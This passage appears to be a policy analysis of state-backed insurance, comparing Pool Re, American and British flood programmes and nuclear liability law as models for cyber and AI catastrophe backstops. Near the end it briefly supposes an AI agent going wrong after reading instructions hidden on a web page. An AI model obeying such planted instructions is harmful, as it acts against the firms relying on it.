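Pool Re has also used discounts to encourage firms to protect their buildings. An early discount of 2.5% on the premium came through a government counter-terrorism programme, according to Insurance Post's *Pool Re to encourage non-members to offer mitigation credit*. In 2018 Pool Re launched a self-assessment tool for medium and large businesses, and its member insurers could offer 5% off to firms that had taken proven protective measures (Insurance Journal, 2018). The discount later rose to 7.5% for firms with at least £50m of insured property, according to youTalk-insurance's *Pool Re video introducing their Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool*. It was 10% by 2022, according to a Pool Re leaflet (2022).

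The evidence that this changed anyone's behaviour is thin. Pool Re says it had increased use of the tool by 40% by March 2024, but a firm can complete an assessment without improving anything. A firm that already had barriers and guards could get the discount without doing anything more. The discount is also small compared with the cost of protection. If a firm pays £20,000 a year for terrorism cover, 10% off saves it £2,000, which might pay for some staff training but not for barriers.

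The move to portfolio pricing may have weakened the incentive further. Each insurer now pays one premium for its whole portfolio and decides what to charge each client. The 2025 scheme guide lists discounts for policies with lower limits but none for protective measures, although Pool Re maintains that its cover can reward such measures.

Martyn's Law, which Parliament passed in 2025, may have more effect than the discounts did. It will require many public venues to prepare for a terrorist attack once a transition period ends in 2027. Jonathan Gray, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, thinks insurers could take account of how well a business complies if the security industry develops a recognised rating. Such a rating would be a better basis for pricing than a firm's assessment of itself.

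### Could the same model cover data and lost sales?

Pool Re presents itself as an adviser to government on other systemic risks that private insurers struggle to cover, but the Treasury has been cautious about widening the guarantee. The Treasury must consent to what the guarantee covers, according to Pool Re's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024), and the cyber extension it approved covers only physical damage. The Treasury's last full review of the scheme, completed in 2022, led to a plan to return terrorism risk to private insurers, whereas a cyber scheme would add to the risks the state carries.

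Private reinsurers have kept covering physical damage. In March 2026, 65 of them renewed their £2.75bn layer, according to Gallin (2026), in *Pool Re finalises renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement*. Their cover matches what Pool Re offers its members, so the renewal doesn't show that they would insure wiped data on the same scale. Corporate buyers welcomed the 2018 extension. John Ludlow, then head of the risk managers' association Airmic (2018), praised it for addressing shared vulnerabilities that could be hugely expensive. But the extension excludes data, so it addresses those vulnerabilities less fully than his praise suggests.

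A cyber pool could copy Pool Re's order of payment, its annual fee and its rule against picking out the worst risks. This would settle in advance who pays, which ministers had not done when they guaranteed Jaguar Land Rover's loan. But the pool would only reinsure policies, so it would not have helped Jaguar Land Rover, which reportedly had no cyber insurance.

Pool Re's prices and limits would be much harder to copy, because they depend on geography. A bomb damages what is near it, so Pool Re can add up the insured property around a likely target and cover lost trade only within a mile of an attack. Malware and faulty software updates are not limited by distance, as NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage showed. Premiums from Leeds and Glasgow help pay the claims after a bomb in London, but firms in all three cities could be claiming after a shared cloud service fails.

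A cyber scheme would also have to decide whether it protects British companies, computers in Britain or sales made in Britain. Pool Re covers property in England, Scotland and Wales, and it is easy to tell whether a building is in one of them. But a British retailer may keep its data in Dublin and lose sales in Paris when someone erases the data.

This objection rules out a simple extension of Pool Re, but not a separate pool with different limits. Insurers could count policies by cloud or AI provider instead of by postcode, although that would not help much with malware that spreads between firms. The likely losses are not prohibitive either. If claims were distributed like premiums, about a fifth of the $27bn worst-case insured loss in the global malware model, or $5.6bn, would fall on policies in Europe, and Pool Re's present fund of £7.4bn could pay all of it.

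A new cyber pool would start without a fund like Pool Re's, which has built up over 33 years, helped by few large claims in recent years and good investment returns. If a cyber catastrophe came in the new pool's first few years, the Treasury would have to lend after a much smaller loss than it would for Pool Re, or the pool would need far more private reinsurance than the cyber market has so far provided.

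## Flood insurance programmes in the United States and Britain

Terrorist attacks are too rare to show much about how state reinsurance affects precautions. Floods happen every year, and researchers can compare places and periods with different insurance rules. Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, and Flood Re has reinsured British homes since 2016. Both charge many customers less than their flood risk costs and are trying to move towards prices that reflect the risk.

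### Cheap cover in exchange for building rules

American private insurers sold flood cover in the early twentieth century, but most stopped after the Mississippi floods of 1927, according to Fabian's *The Price of Risk* (2024). A large river can flood thousands of neighbouring policyholders at once. People on high ground also have little reason to buy cover, so an insurer's customers are mostly those likely to claim. For four decades after 1927, flood victims relied on federal disaster aid.

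Congress wanted insurance to replace some of that aid and to discourage building in dangerous places. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025) explains that towns and counties can choose whether to join. Those that join must adopt a flood map from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and enforce minimum building rules wherever the yearly chance of flooding is at least 1%. Most importantly, the lowest floor of a new home in that zone must be at or above the expected height of such a flood. Owners in the zone must also have flood cover to get a federally backed mortgage. If a town or county does not join, its residents cannot buy federal flood insurance.

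The government is the insurer under the US flood programme, whereas under the terrorism schemes it backs private insurers. Private companies sell most of the flood policies and handle the claims for a fee, but they bear none of the losses. A policy pays up to $250,000 for a house and $100,000 for its contents. It does not cover lost business, which makes up much of the cost of a cyber attack.

Towns enforce the building rules, and FEMA sends inspectors to check on the towns. Two reviews for FEMA estimated that 70% to 85% of communities complied with the standards, and that only 58% to 70% of buildings met them in full. Lenders have not fully enforced the insurance requirement either. In New York City, 61% of mortgaged properties in the flood zone had cover in 2012 and 73% in 2016.

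In May 2026 the programme had 4.55 million policies and private insurers had about 643,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). The programme provides more than $1.3tn of cover and collects about $4.6bn a year, roughly $1,000 per policy. FEMA estimates that only about 4% of American homeowners have flood insurance.

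### Subsidies and debt

Congress discounted flood insurance for houses that predated their town's first flood map, since their owners had built or bought without knowing the risk. Officials thought the discount would be temporary because floods would eventually destroy these houses. In October 2023, 15% of policies still had it. Another 15% kept an old, cheaper rate after a new map put the property in a higher-risk category.

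Even full-price premiums were crude, because they depended mainly on the flood zone, the type of building and, inside the high-risk zone, the building's elevation. Fabian notes that the same house in the same kind of zone cost the same to insure in Rhode Island as in Florida, where the risk is much higher.

Until 2005 the programme mostly covered its costs and took only small loans from the US Treasury. It then borrowed heavily after Hurricane Katrina and again after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In September 2017 it reached its legal borrowing limit of $30.4bn. The following month Congress cancelled $16bn of the debt so that the programme could pay claims from three more hurricanes. By April 2025 it owed $22.5bn and was paying about $1.7m a day in interest. It has repaid only $2.82bn of principal since 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

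Policyholders are supposed to repay the remaining debt. GAO calculated that repaying it over 30 years would require a surcharge of about 60% on each policy in the first year. Current customers would pay for floods that happened before many of them bought cover. Some would cancel, leaving fewer people to share the debt and more to depend on disaster aid.

Low prices explain only part of the borrowing. FEMA estimates a 1% to 2% chance each year of a storm that costs the programme at least as much as Katrina did, about $21.2bn in today's money. One such storm would use up more than four years of revenue. Even an insurer with accurate prices would have to borrow if the storm came before it had built up a reserve.

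### Resistance to risk-based prices

In 2012 Congress voted to phase out most of the subsidies. Two years later it reversed much of that decision.

| Property with a subsidised premium | 2012 law | 2014 law |
|---|---|---|
| Main home, already insured | Full price within five years of a new map | Rises of 5% to 15% a year |
| Main home bought after the 2012 law | Full price at once | Rises of 5% to 15% a year |
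| Second home or business | Rises of 25% a year | Unchanged |
| Home with severe repeated losses | Rises of 25% a year | Unchanged |

In October 2021, a reform called Risk Rating 2.0 changed how FEMA calculates the full price. FEMA now assesses each property's risk separately and counts flooding from heavy rain as well as from rivers and the sea. GAO found that about 66% of premiums rose in the first year.

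Yearly increases are still capped at 18% for a main home and 25% for other policies. If a family pays $1,000 and the full price is $4,000, reaching it will take nine increases of 18%, even if the risk does not grow. GAO estimated that 95% of policies might not reach the full price until 2037, 25 years after Congress first voted to end the subsidies.

Congress has also failed to agree on a long-term renewal of the programme, and passed 35 short-term renewals between 2017 and August 2026. The programme's authority lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress restored it only in the November law that reopened the government, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *NFIP reauthorization included in spending bill* (2025) reported.

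In May 2026 a council appointed to review FEMA proposed moving policies to private insurers willing to take them. The Congressional Research Service warns that private insurers would pick the safer homes. The programme cannot refuse a home because of its risk, so it would keep the riskiest ones and have less income to pay for flood maps. Pool Re avoids this problem by making its members pass on all their eligible terrorism policies.

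### Did cheap insurance encourage building?

It probably did, although the building rules worked in the opposite direction.

Peralta and Scott (2023), in *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?*, used tax records to follow county populations from 1990 to 2011. A town could fully join the programme only after FEMA had mapped it in detail, and FEMA's regional offices used inconsistent criteria to choose which towns to map first. Peralta and Scott therefore treated the timing of the maps as close to random. They found that access to the programme raised population by 4% to 5%, and by about five percentage points more in places where past flooding was one standard deviation above average. Most of the population increase came from residents who would otherwise have left.

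The study measures the effect of everything that came with full membership, including better maps and building rules, so it cannot isolate the effect of the subsidy. It also covers places that joined late, which may differ from those that joined in the 1970s.

The findings from Florida are more mixed. Browne, Dehring and colleagues (2019), in *Does National Flood Insurance Program Participation Induce Housing Development?*, compared counties as their communities joined the programme at different times. Housing construction rose in inland counties but fell in coastal counties with an average amount of flood-zone land. The researchers suggest that on the coast, the cost of meeting the building rules outweighed the attraction of cheap insurance. Both studies can be right, since many flood-prone places are inland.

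Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, studied floodplain rules by digitising some of Florida's earliest flood maps and comparing land on either side of the old boundaries. Early mapmakers drew these lines so roughly that the true risk was similar just inside and just outside. Land just inside had 9% less development. The rules also increased the share of new houses on raised foundations by 27 percentage points.

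The researchers then used a model of the housing market to estimate that the rules cut expected flood damage across the whole flood zone by 60%. Three quarters of the reduction came from raising houses and the rest from building elsewhere. The estimate depends on the model, because nobody can observe where Florida's builders would have built without the rules.

If these estimates are roughly right, the rules prevented far more damage to new houses than the extra residents caused. But Ostriker and Russo estimate that the rules achieved at most about a tenth of the possible benefit, because they forced expensive changes on fairly safe sites and still allowed too much building on the most dangerous ones.

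Fabian's study comes closest to isolating the effect of price, because the 2021 reform changed premiums without changing the building rules or who could buy cover. Fabian calculated the old and new premium for every land parcel in Florida and North Carolina, then compared construction from 2016 to 2023 in areas with large and small premium changes. The reform reduced the share of new development by 27% in North Carolina and 10% in Florida, relative to the average in the comparison areas.

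Fabian attributes the Florida result to moral hazard. The decline was mainly in flood zones and in places with many second homes, where buyers had known the risk and accepted it because insurance was cheap. In North Carolina most of the decline was outside the flood zones, in areas with little experience of hurricanes. Builders and buyers there seem to have learned about the risk from the new prices. The study covers only about two years after the reform, so some of the decline may be projects that developers postponed rather than abandoned.

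A 10% rise in the premium reduced development modestly, by about 3% in North Carolina and 1% in Florida.

Researchers also disagree about what happens when the government withdraws support altogether, as it did for undeveloped stretches of coast in the Coastal Barrier Resources System. An earlier study found over 75% less development inside the system than just outside it. Druckenmiller and Liao, in *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation*, object that the two areas were never comparable if officials drew the boundaries around land with few buildings. The objection is strong, so the 75% figure should not be used to predict what would happen if flood insurance ended elsewhere.

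### Do owners and towns protect what they have?

There is much better evidence on where people live than on whether insured households take fewer precautions at home. Comparing insured and uninsured homes can mislead, because cautious people may buy both insurance and flood barriers. Ostriker and Russo found that buyers were not willing to pay more for a raised house, even though it would suffer less damage. If owners value protection that little, they would probably neglect it without insurance too, so removing the subsidy might not make them raise their homes.

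FEMA tries to reward precautions through the Community Rating System, which gives discounts to whole communities. A town earns points for going beyond the minimum rules, for instance by restricting construction further, maintaining drainage or warning residents of floods. The points place it in one of ten classes, and each step above the lowest class takes another 5% off premiums, up to 45%. In a town with 2,000 policies at a full price of $1,000 each, moving up one class saves residents a total of $100,000 a year.

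By April 2024, 1,752 of the programme's more than 22,000 communities had joined the discount system. They are mostly larger communities, and in 2017 they accounted for over 70% of policies, according to *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026). FEMA funds the discounts by adding a charge to every policy in the state, so a town with a small discount can pay more in charges than it saves.

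It is hard to tell whether the discounts reduce losses. Towns that apply may have been willing to do the work anyway. Towns also earn some of the points for leaflets and other outreach, which prevent damage only if residents act on them. More than two decades after the system began, *Does the Community Rating System Work?* (2018) described its effect on claims as unclear.

The programme has been weakest at handling homes that flood repeatedly. It cannot refuse to insure them, and FEMA cannot expel a town for having too many claims. A home counts as a severe case after four claims of more than $5,000 each that total over $20,000, or after two that together exceed its value. FEMA can then raise a subsidised premium by 25% a year. Owners who refuse an offer of help to raise or relocate the house lose the subsidy at once. The condition is sensible but depends on FEMA having the money to make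 the offer. Congress provided $3.5bn for such work over the five years to 2026.

### Flood Re and its planned end

Britain kept private flood insurers and set up a reinsurer, Flood Re, to back them. A household buys ordinary home insurance, and its insurer can pass the flood risk to Flood Re for a fixed premium that depends on the home's council tax band, a rough measure of its value. If the home floods, the insurer pays the claim and recovers the money from Flood Re.

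The premiums are too low to cover the claims, so Flood Re also collects a levy from all household insurers. The levy rose from £135m to £160m a year in April 2025, according to Flood Re's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026). That is roughly £450 for each of the about 353,000 policies in the scheme. People whose homes will never flood pay most of the levy through their own premiums. Flood Re covers claims up to £3.2bn a year, which should be enough for a once-in-200-years flood.

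The scheme has made insurance easier to get. The average quote for a household with a past flood claim fell from about £4,400 before the scheme began to about £1,316 in March 2026. By then, 96% of households at high risk could get quotes from at least 15 insurers.

The subsidy does not reliably go to those who need it most. Flood Re (2026) says it has recently spent more on repairs to homes in the two highest tax bands than to homes in the two lowest, although the highest bands contain less than 4% of homes and the lowest about 45%. It has raised premiums for expensive homes, and in April 2027 it will more than halve its charge for contents-only cover in the lowest bands.

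Homes built since 2009 cannot join Flood Re. Propertymark's *Flood Re reforms will reshape premiums and reward resilient homes* lists many leaseholders and private landlords as also unable to benefit, and the government has no plans to include businesses. The cut-off withholds the subsidy from new construction, where Fabian found that price matters. However, it does not ban building on flood plains, and a developer who sells soon afterwards may care little about the buyer's future premiums. Newcastle University (2026) warns that the government's target of 1.5 million new homes in England by 2029 could push builders onto cheaper land that is more likely to flood.

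Flood Re's fixed premium gives owners no reward for protecting homes already in the scheme. In its first statutory review, in 2019, Flood Re proposed a discount for protected homes and a scheme called Build Back Better. The latter lets insurers spend up to £10,000 beyond the cost of ordinary repairs on measures such as flood doors, and recover the money from Flood Re.

Build Back Better began in 2022. Flood Re's second review, in 2024, found that insurers with more than 70% of the market offered it, but that only about 30% of flooded households had used it in recent floods (CoastAdapt, *Flood Re in the UK*). Use also varied considerably between insurers after three storms in the winter of 2023–24 (Willard, 2024, *Flood Re sees strong financial performance, securing profit of £23.8m*), which suggests that uptake depends a lot on how insurers present the offer. The 2026 annual report still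 described the uptake of protective measures as inconsistent, and attributed one claim in eight to homes that had flooded before.

Few households use Build Back Better even though they do not have to pay for the work, so subsidised premiums cannot be the only reason people leave their homes unprotected. Many families presumably want to move back in as soon as possible after a flood.

The government and Flood Re announced stronger incentives in July 2026. Flood Re will accept a smaller claim from an insurer that has not offered Build Back Better. It will also give discounts to households that get a certificate of their home's flood resilience or complete an equivalent self-assessment. These changes will start in 2028, according to Westminster Brief's *Flood Insurance*, nine years after Flood Re first proposed discounts. A self-assessment that earns a discount without any improvement would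 repeat a weakness of Pool Re's scheme.

Flood Re is due to close in 2039, when insurers are supposed to charge each home for its own risk. Few countries have set a firm end date for such support. The date should give households and ministers time to prepare, but Flood Re says that many of the homes it supports would face much higher premiums if the scheme closed today. In May 2026 the Climate Change Committee, which advises the government, said the date was already creating uncertainty in the insurance market. It asked for a public decision on the scheme's future within five years, Insurance Journal reported. Judging by the American subsidies for older houses, ministers may find it easier to extend the scheme than to let those premiums rise.

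### From flood plains to software

Flood insurance suggests that conditions on cover can reduce damage more than small discounts do. Florida's building rules greatly reduced expected damage, whereas a 10% change in premiums had little effect on construction. A state cyber scheme could require firms to keep offline backups and test that they can restore them. It would also need inspections, since up to 42% of buildings in the American flood programme did not fully meet its rules.

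Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. The American flood programme weakened those efforts by charging crude prices and accepting almost every home. If the state reinsured cyber policies rather than selling them, private insurers could still price each client individually and turn some away. They would have more reason to do so if the state charged them more for insuring careless firms.

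A cyber scheme should also start with premiums that roughly match the risk. Once people have bought houses on the assumption that cover will stay cheap, politicians find it very hard to raise premiums, and firms that had built their systems around cheap cover would lobby against increases too. As a compromise modelled on Britain's rule for new homes, the state could subsidise cover for old systems for a few years and require new ones to meet a standard from the start. Firms replace software much faster than people replace houses, so the subsidy could end sooner than a flood subsidy can.

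The flood programmes' method of measuring risk does not carry over to cyber and AI risk. A new American flood map takes three to five years, sometimes more than six, and mapmakers still make serious mistakes. *Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information* (Weill, 2023) found that updates after Hurricane Katrina wrongly left five million properties out of the high-risk zones and reduced the number of people with insurance. In Florida, the boundaries have become more irregular in heavily developed areas, and *The Shape of Regulation* (Ostriker and Russo, 2025) found no connection between this and changes in risk from protective work. One plausible reason is that owners have petitioned to have their land removed from the zone. Firms would have the same motive to contest being placed in a high-risk cyber category.

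A map of cyber risk would be out of date before it was finished. The website owners who had to install PHP's emergency fixes in October 2026 had been running software that seemed safe the week before. A raised house stays above the same flood level for decades, but a firm can pass a security inspection and be vulnerable a month later because someone has discovered a new flaw or an employee has changed a setting. Unlike floodwater, attackers also seek out unprotected targets, and they change their methods when most firms adopt the same defence. Cyber insurers therefore need to check clients' systems continuously, and a state scheme would need authority to change its security requirements within days.

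The closest cyber equivalent of building on a flood plain is relying on a cloud or AI provider that thousands of other firms also use. But unlike a house on a flood plain, which is dangerous for its owner, a popular provider may be the safest choice for each firm and still expose insurers to an enormous number of claims at once. A premium based only on each firm's own chance of a loss would not reflect this shared risk. To discourage concentration, insurers or the state would have to charge extra for dependence on the largest providers, and firms might reasonably object to paying more for choosing the most reliable service.

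## Nuclear liability law and the proposals for an AI backstop

Several proposals for an AI backstop take American nuclear law as their model. Reactor owners, like the leading AI developers, are a small group of companies whose failures could harm many other people. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what those owners can owe for an accident and makes them share the cost. For large reactors, the Act commits Congress only to consider what to do about damages above that limit, although its admirers often describe the federal government as the final payer.

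### Who pays after a nuclear accident

In the 1950s insurers offered reactor owners much less cover than a severe accident might require. Congress capped the owners' liability and promised public money up to the cap. The formula is still in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, where it now applies to small reactors. The government adds $500m to the first $60m of private cover. Its share shrinks by a dollar for each further dollar of private cover, so the total stays at $560m. By 1975 private insurance had reached $125m and the federal share had fallen to $435m, according to a memo in the Ford Library.

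Congress later replaced the federal money for large reactors with a pool that their owners fund. Each site now carries $500m of private liability insurance. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes this as a lifetime limit, so claims from one accident leave less for the next. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $158m per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the pool comes to $15.0bn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Adding the private insurance and a possible 5% surcharge brings the total to about $16.3bn. Trout and colleagues' figure of about $13bn for the pool is out of date.

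Owners contribute to the pool after an accident, at no more than $24.7m per reactor a year, so a full contribution takes more than six years. If victims need the money sooner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask Congress for an advance, which the owners repay with interest.

The Act also makes the reactor's owner bear all liability to the public. After a severe release, the owner gives up most legal defences, so victims need not prove that anyone was careless. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

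No accident has yet exhausted the private insurance. The largest claims, totalling about $71m in today's money, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The pool is therefore untested, and a much worse accident could exceed it. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost the Japanese public more than $90bn. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8bn.

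### What Congress has promised above the limit

If damages exceed the limit, Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly. Within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the limit, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess damage, possible sources of funding, and at least one compensation plan. The Act expedites Senate consideration of the plan, with at most ten hours of debate. It also leaves Congress free to tax the reactor owners.

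But the Act sets aside no money for these claims, and Congress can reject the plan. Meanwhile, payments cannot exceed 15% of the limit, or about $2.4bn, without the court's approval, partly so that some money remains for people whose illnesses appear years later.

The law therefore firmly protects owners from claims above the limit but does not guarantee that victims will be compensated for losses above it. Price-Anderson's third and top layer is not a backstop, because it contains no advance commitment to pay. Trout and colleagues say the government covers that layer, and CSIS says it backs the other two, but both overstate what the law guarantees for large reactors.

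Other parts of the law do contain federal guarantees. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74m of private insurance, and the government would pay further claims up to the $560m limit. The Department of Energy also covers its nuclear contractors for up to $16.6bn per accident. Designers of an AI scheme who want a federal guarantee should copy these clauses.

### Trout's fee for each training run

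*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory federal scheme for developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. The government would cover them for disasters too large for private insurers and charge a fee for each training run. It would deal with developers directly rather than through insurers, so that it could charge safer ones less.

Price-Anderson's own fee offers no such reward. The standard rate is $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of a reactor's heat output, so the owner of a 3,000-megawatt reactor would pay $90,000 a year however well it ran the plant. Trout argues that such a fee could influence only the choice of reactor size.

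Under the AI scheme, a government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is. Suppose the agency values a disaster at $100bn and the experts put the chance of a training run causing it at 0.1%. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $100m. If the developer's safety work convinced the experts that the chance was 0.05%, the fee would fall to $50m.

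Developers would want to understate the risk, so the agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. It would also pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. If experts expect 15% of their colleagues to choose "above 1%" and 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest too.

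The method rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, even if those beliefs are wrong. If the experts share a mistaken belief, there may be no losses for decades to correct it. Even so, a fee based on their estimates would give developers more reason to reduce risk than a fee based only on a model's size.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, with larger grants for projects that several developers support. Under a matching formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If four developers give a project $1m each, it receives $16m, of which the government pays $12m. If one developer gives $4m, the government adds nothing. The formula helps fund research that benefits every developer but that each would prefer a competitor to pay for.

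The companion paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) covers losses that are catastrophic but still insurable. Trout proposes making developers of the most advanced models solely liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", without proof of fault, and requiring them to insure against it. As with reactors, the law would cap their liability. A developer can't pay more than it owns, so a cap above that amount, backed by compulsory insurance, could leave victims with more money than unlimited liability would. Trout doubts that raising the cap far above $200bn would make developers more careful.

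### The July 2026 report and its $100bn scenario

Trout wrote both papers as an independent researcher and later joined AIUC, which sells AI insurance. He is the lead author of the 37-author report on insuring AI agents, and three of his co-authors also work for AIUC. Other co-authors work for insurers, the broker Aon, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. The report notes that not all of its authors endorse every claim.

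Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without overwhelming them. For losses above roughly $50bn, they think governments must provide most of the money. For losses in between, AI developers could own a mutual insurer that covers them, and investors could buy catastrophe bonds. In return for a guarantee, the government could demand security measures, disclosure and premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores that no private company could produce, based on classified tests of a model's ability to help with hacking or biological weapons.

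Their $100bn scenario supports arranging a government guarantee early. In the scenario, an AI disaster causes about $100bn of direct damage, after which insurers withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, regulators react harshly and investors sell. The slowdown costs the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. The scenario has no stated probability, so a government cannot use it to price a guarantee.

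The comparison with the attacks of 11 September 2001 gives the multi-trillion figure little support. The report estimates that those attacks caused about $56bn of losses in lives and property and about $150bn in total, in today's money. The total was less than three times the direct loss, whereas in the AI scenario it would have to be at least twenty times. Trout and colleagues point out that AI investment now drives much of American growth, so a loss of confidence could do more damage than it did in 2001. But a backstop could prevent only the part of the slowdown that comes from insurers' withdrawal, because it would not stop investors from selling AI shares.

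### A backstop prepared in stages

CSIS published its plan in 2026 with sponsorship from Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed private bodies to verify AI systems. One of the plan's four recommendations is that governments license such bodies. The sponsorship, which CSIS discloses, is a stronger reason for caution about the verification proposal than about the backstop. Someone from Fathom also co-wrote the AIUC-led report.

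The plan starts with a national database of AI incidents and a working group to find out which AI losses businesses cannot insure. Congress would prepare the backstop but use this evidence to set its size. Private insurers would pay first, then the industry through charges collected after the event, and the federal government last. CSIS prefers this structure to the terrorism programme, which it criticises for working as a subsidy. However, CSIS opens by calling for a backstop in the style of that programme.

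According to the paper, Trout and colleagues sketch an AI scheme with about $500m of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But they give $500m as the private layer for nuclear accidents and label the proportions in their AI diagram as illustrative, so the amounts are best treated as placeholders.

### Splitting a $5bn loss and a $100bn loss

Suppose the first $500m comes from private insurance, the next $20bn from a pool of AI developers, and everything above that from the state.

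| Total loss | Private insurance | Developers' pool | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $0.5bn | $4.5bn | Nothing |
| $100bn | $0.5bn | $20bn | $79.5bn |

If Congress copied Price-Anderson's wording, the $79.5bn would depend on a vote after the disaster.

The state might have to provide cash even for the smaller loss. Reactor owners pay at most about 16% of their maximum contribution each year. Under the same rule, the developers' pool would raise about $3.1bn in the first year, so the state would have to lend $1.4bn to pay all the victims of the $5bn loss promptly.

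The pool would also have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If five developers shared it equally, each could owe $4bn. After an accident at one reactor, the owners of others may still be able to sell electricity and pay their share, but an AI catastrophe could drive customers and investors away from every developer at once. If two of the five could not pay, the pool would shrink to $12bn and the state's share of the $100bn loss would rise to $87.5bn. An AI scheme would need a provision like the one in Price-Anderson that lets the regulator guarantee an owner's contribution and take a claim on the reactor and its revenue as security.

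The example also assumes that one policy pays the first $500m, which would be true if the law made the developer solely liable. But developers' contracts now limit what business customers can recover from them, often to a year's fees. Unless the law overrode those terms, customers and their insurers would bear most of the loss before the pool paid anything. If 3,000 customers each had $1m of cover, their insurers could owe $3bn in total. CSIS recognises that an AI scheme needs a new way to divide retentions between developers and the businesses that use their models.

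### How far AI developers resemble reactor owners

The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). One agency regulates them all, and an accident at one would probably do most of its damage in the surrounding region. By contrast, businesses have built AI models into millions of processes, and a defect in a model can cause losses in every industry and many countries at once. CSIS raises this objection itself and concludes that an AI version of Price-Anderson would have to look very different.

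The advocates' best reply is that few companies train the most advanced models, even though the models have many users. A regulator can identify those companies and charge them, as Trout proposes. That settles who funds the scheme, but not how to count the losses and trace them to a model, which is harder.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives a weaker reply to critics who objected that nuclear weapons involve central control, physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events, none of which applies to AI. It answers that its comparison is with civilian power stations. But power stations also stay in one place under a licensed operator, so the objection applies to that comparison too.

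Dividing the bill among AI developers could take years. Large reactors all face the same maximum charge, but developers could argue over whether to pay according to revenue, computing power or number of users. The nuclear industry has had a similar dispute over an international compensation fund. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to write a formula for charging nuclear suppliers, and the department was still working on it in February 2025.

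European nuclear law offers another way to fund the upper layers. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention requires at least €700m of private cover, €500m from the country concerned and €300m jointly from member states. These public layers are small, but governments agree to them before an accident.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest for open-weight models. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it, alter it and run it privately. The developer cannot recall those copies the way a reactor owner can shut down a faulty reactor. The developer would still owe Trout's fee, because it is due at training, before anyone decides whether to publish the model. However, someone could later remove the model's safeguards using too little computing power to owe a fee, and a developer abroad might refuse to pay. Charging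 open-weight developers for everything others did with their models could end open release, but exempting them would make their competitors pay, through the pool, for harm from models they did not make.

### Deciding what counts as an AI catastrophe

CSIS wants the law to define in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the loss must be, and which official certifies it. It cites the Merck litigation as a warning against unclear wording. Trout suggests that the criteria for a Critical AI Occurrence could include a monetary threshold, particular technical failures, threats such as biological weapons, and damage to critical infrastructure.

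The most important choice is whether to base the trigger on cause or size. The table applies both triggers to four events that each cost $30bn.

| Event | Trigger: failure of an AI model | Trigger: size of the digital loss |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's faulty update misleads thousands of firms | Pays | Pays |
| Criminals use an AI model to write destructive malware | Disputed, since the model did what they asked | Pays |
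| An altered open-weight model attacks hospitals | Disputed, and the evidence may be missing | Pays |
| A security company's faulty file crashes computers, with no AI involved | Does not pay | Pays |

A trigger based on cause would bring back the attribution disputes that followed NotPetya. Trout and colleagues describe the work needed to show whether a foundation model or a customer's own software was at fault. Investigators might have to run the same requests on the model alone, check any data the customer added, and examine records of every tool the system used. If an AI agent went wrong after reading instructions hidden on a web page, the page might have changed before investigators looked at it.

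A trigger based on the size of losses would be quicker and easier to apply, but it would charge AI developers for disasters in which AI played no part. Congress could instead have the state pay once losses passed the threshold, and have investigators decide afterwards who must repay it. If they found that an AI model caused the losses, the developers' pool would reimburse the state up to the pool's limit. Otherwise the state could recover the money through a surcharge on cyber policies, much as the terrorism programme does on commercial policies. This would commit the state to covering more events, but victims would not have to wait for the investigation.

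Someone would still have to certify losses under an AI backstop. Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury Secretary does this, with no deadline and no appeal. The Treasury can add up insurance claims, but it has no particular expertise in AI. Developers hold much of the technical evidence and have an interest in the result. Congress could have the Treasury decide by a deadline whether losses have reached the threshold, and have a technical agency investigate the cause, with power to demand developers' records.

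### Acting before there are loss data

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate the right size or price for a backstop from past claims. CSIS warns that Congress would be acting "in the dark" if it authorised one now, so the CSIS plan begins with the database. Trout and colleagues think waiting is the greater mistake, because insurers could withdraw abruptly after a disaster.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Congress could settle the rules before the amounts. It needs loss data to choose between a $20bn pool and a $50bn one, but not to decide who certifies an event, who pays first or what records developers must keep. If a catastrophe came after the rules were settled but before the amounts were, a government would have to improvise less than Britain's did for Jaguar Land Rover.

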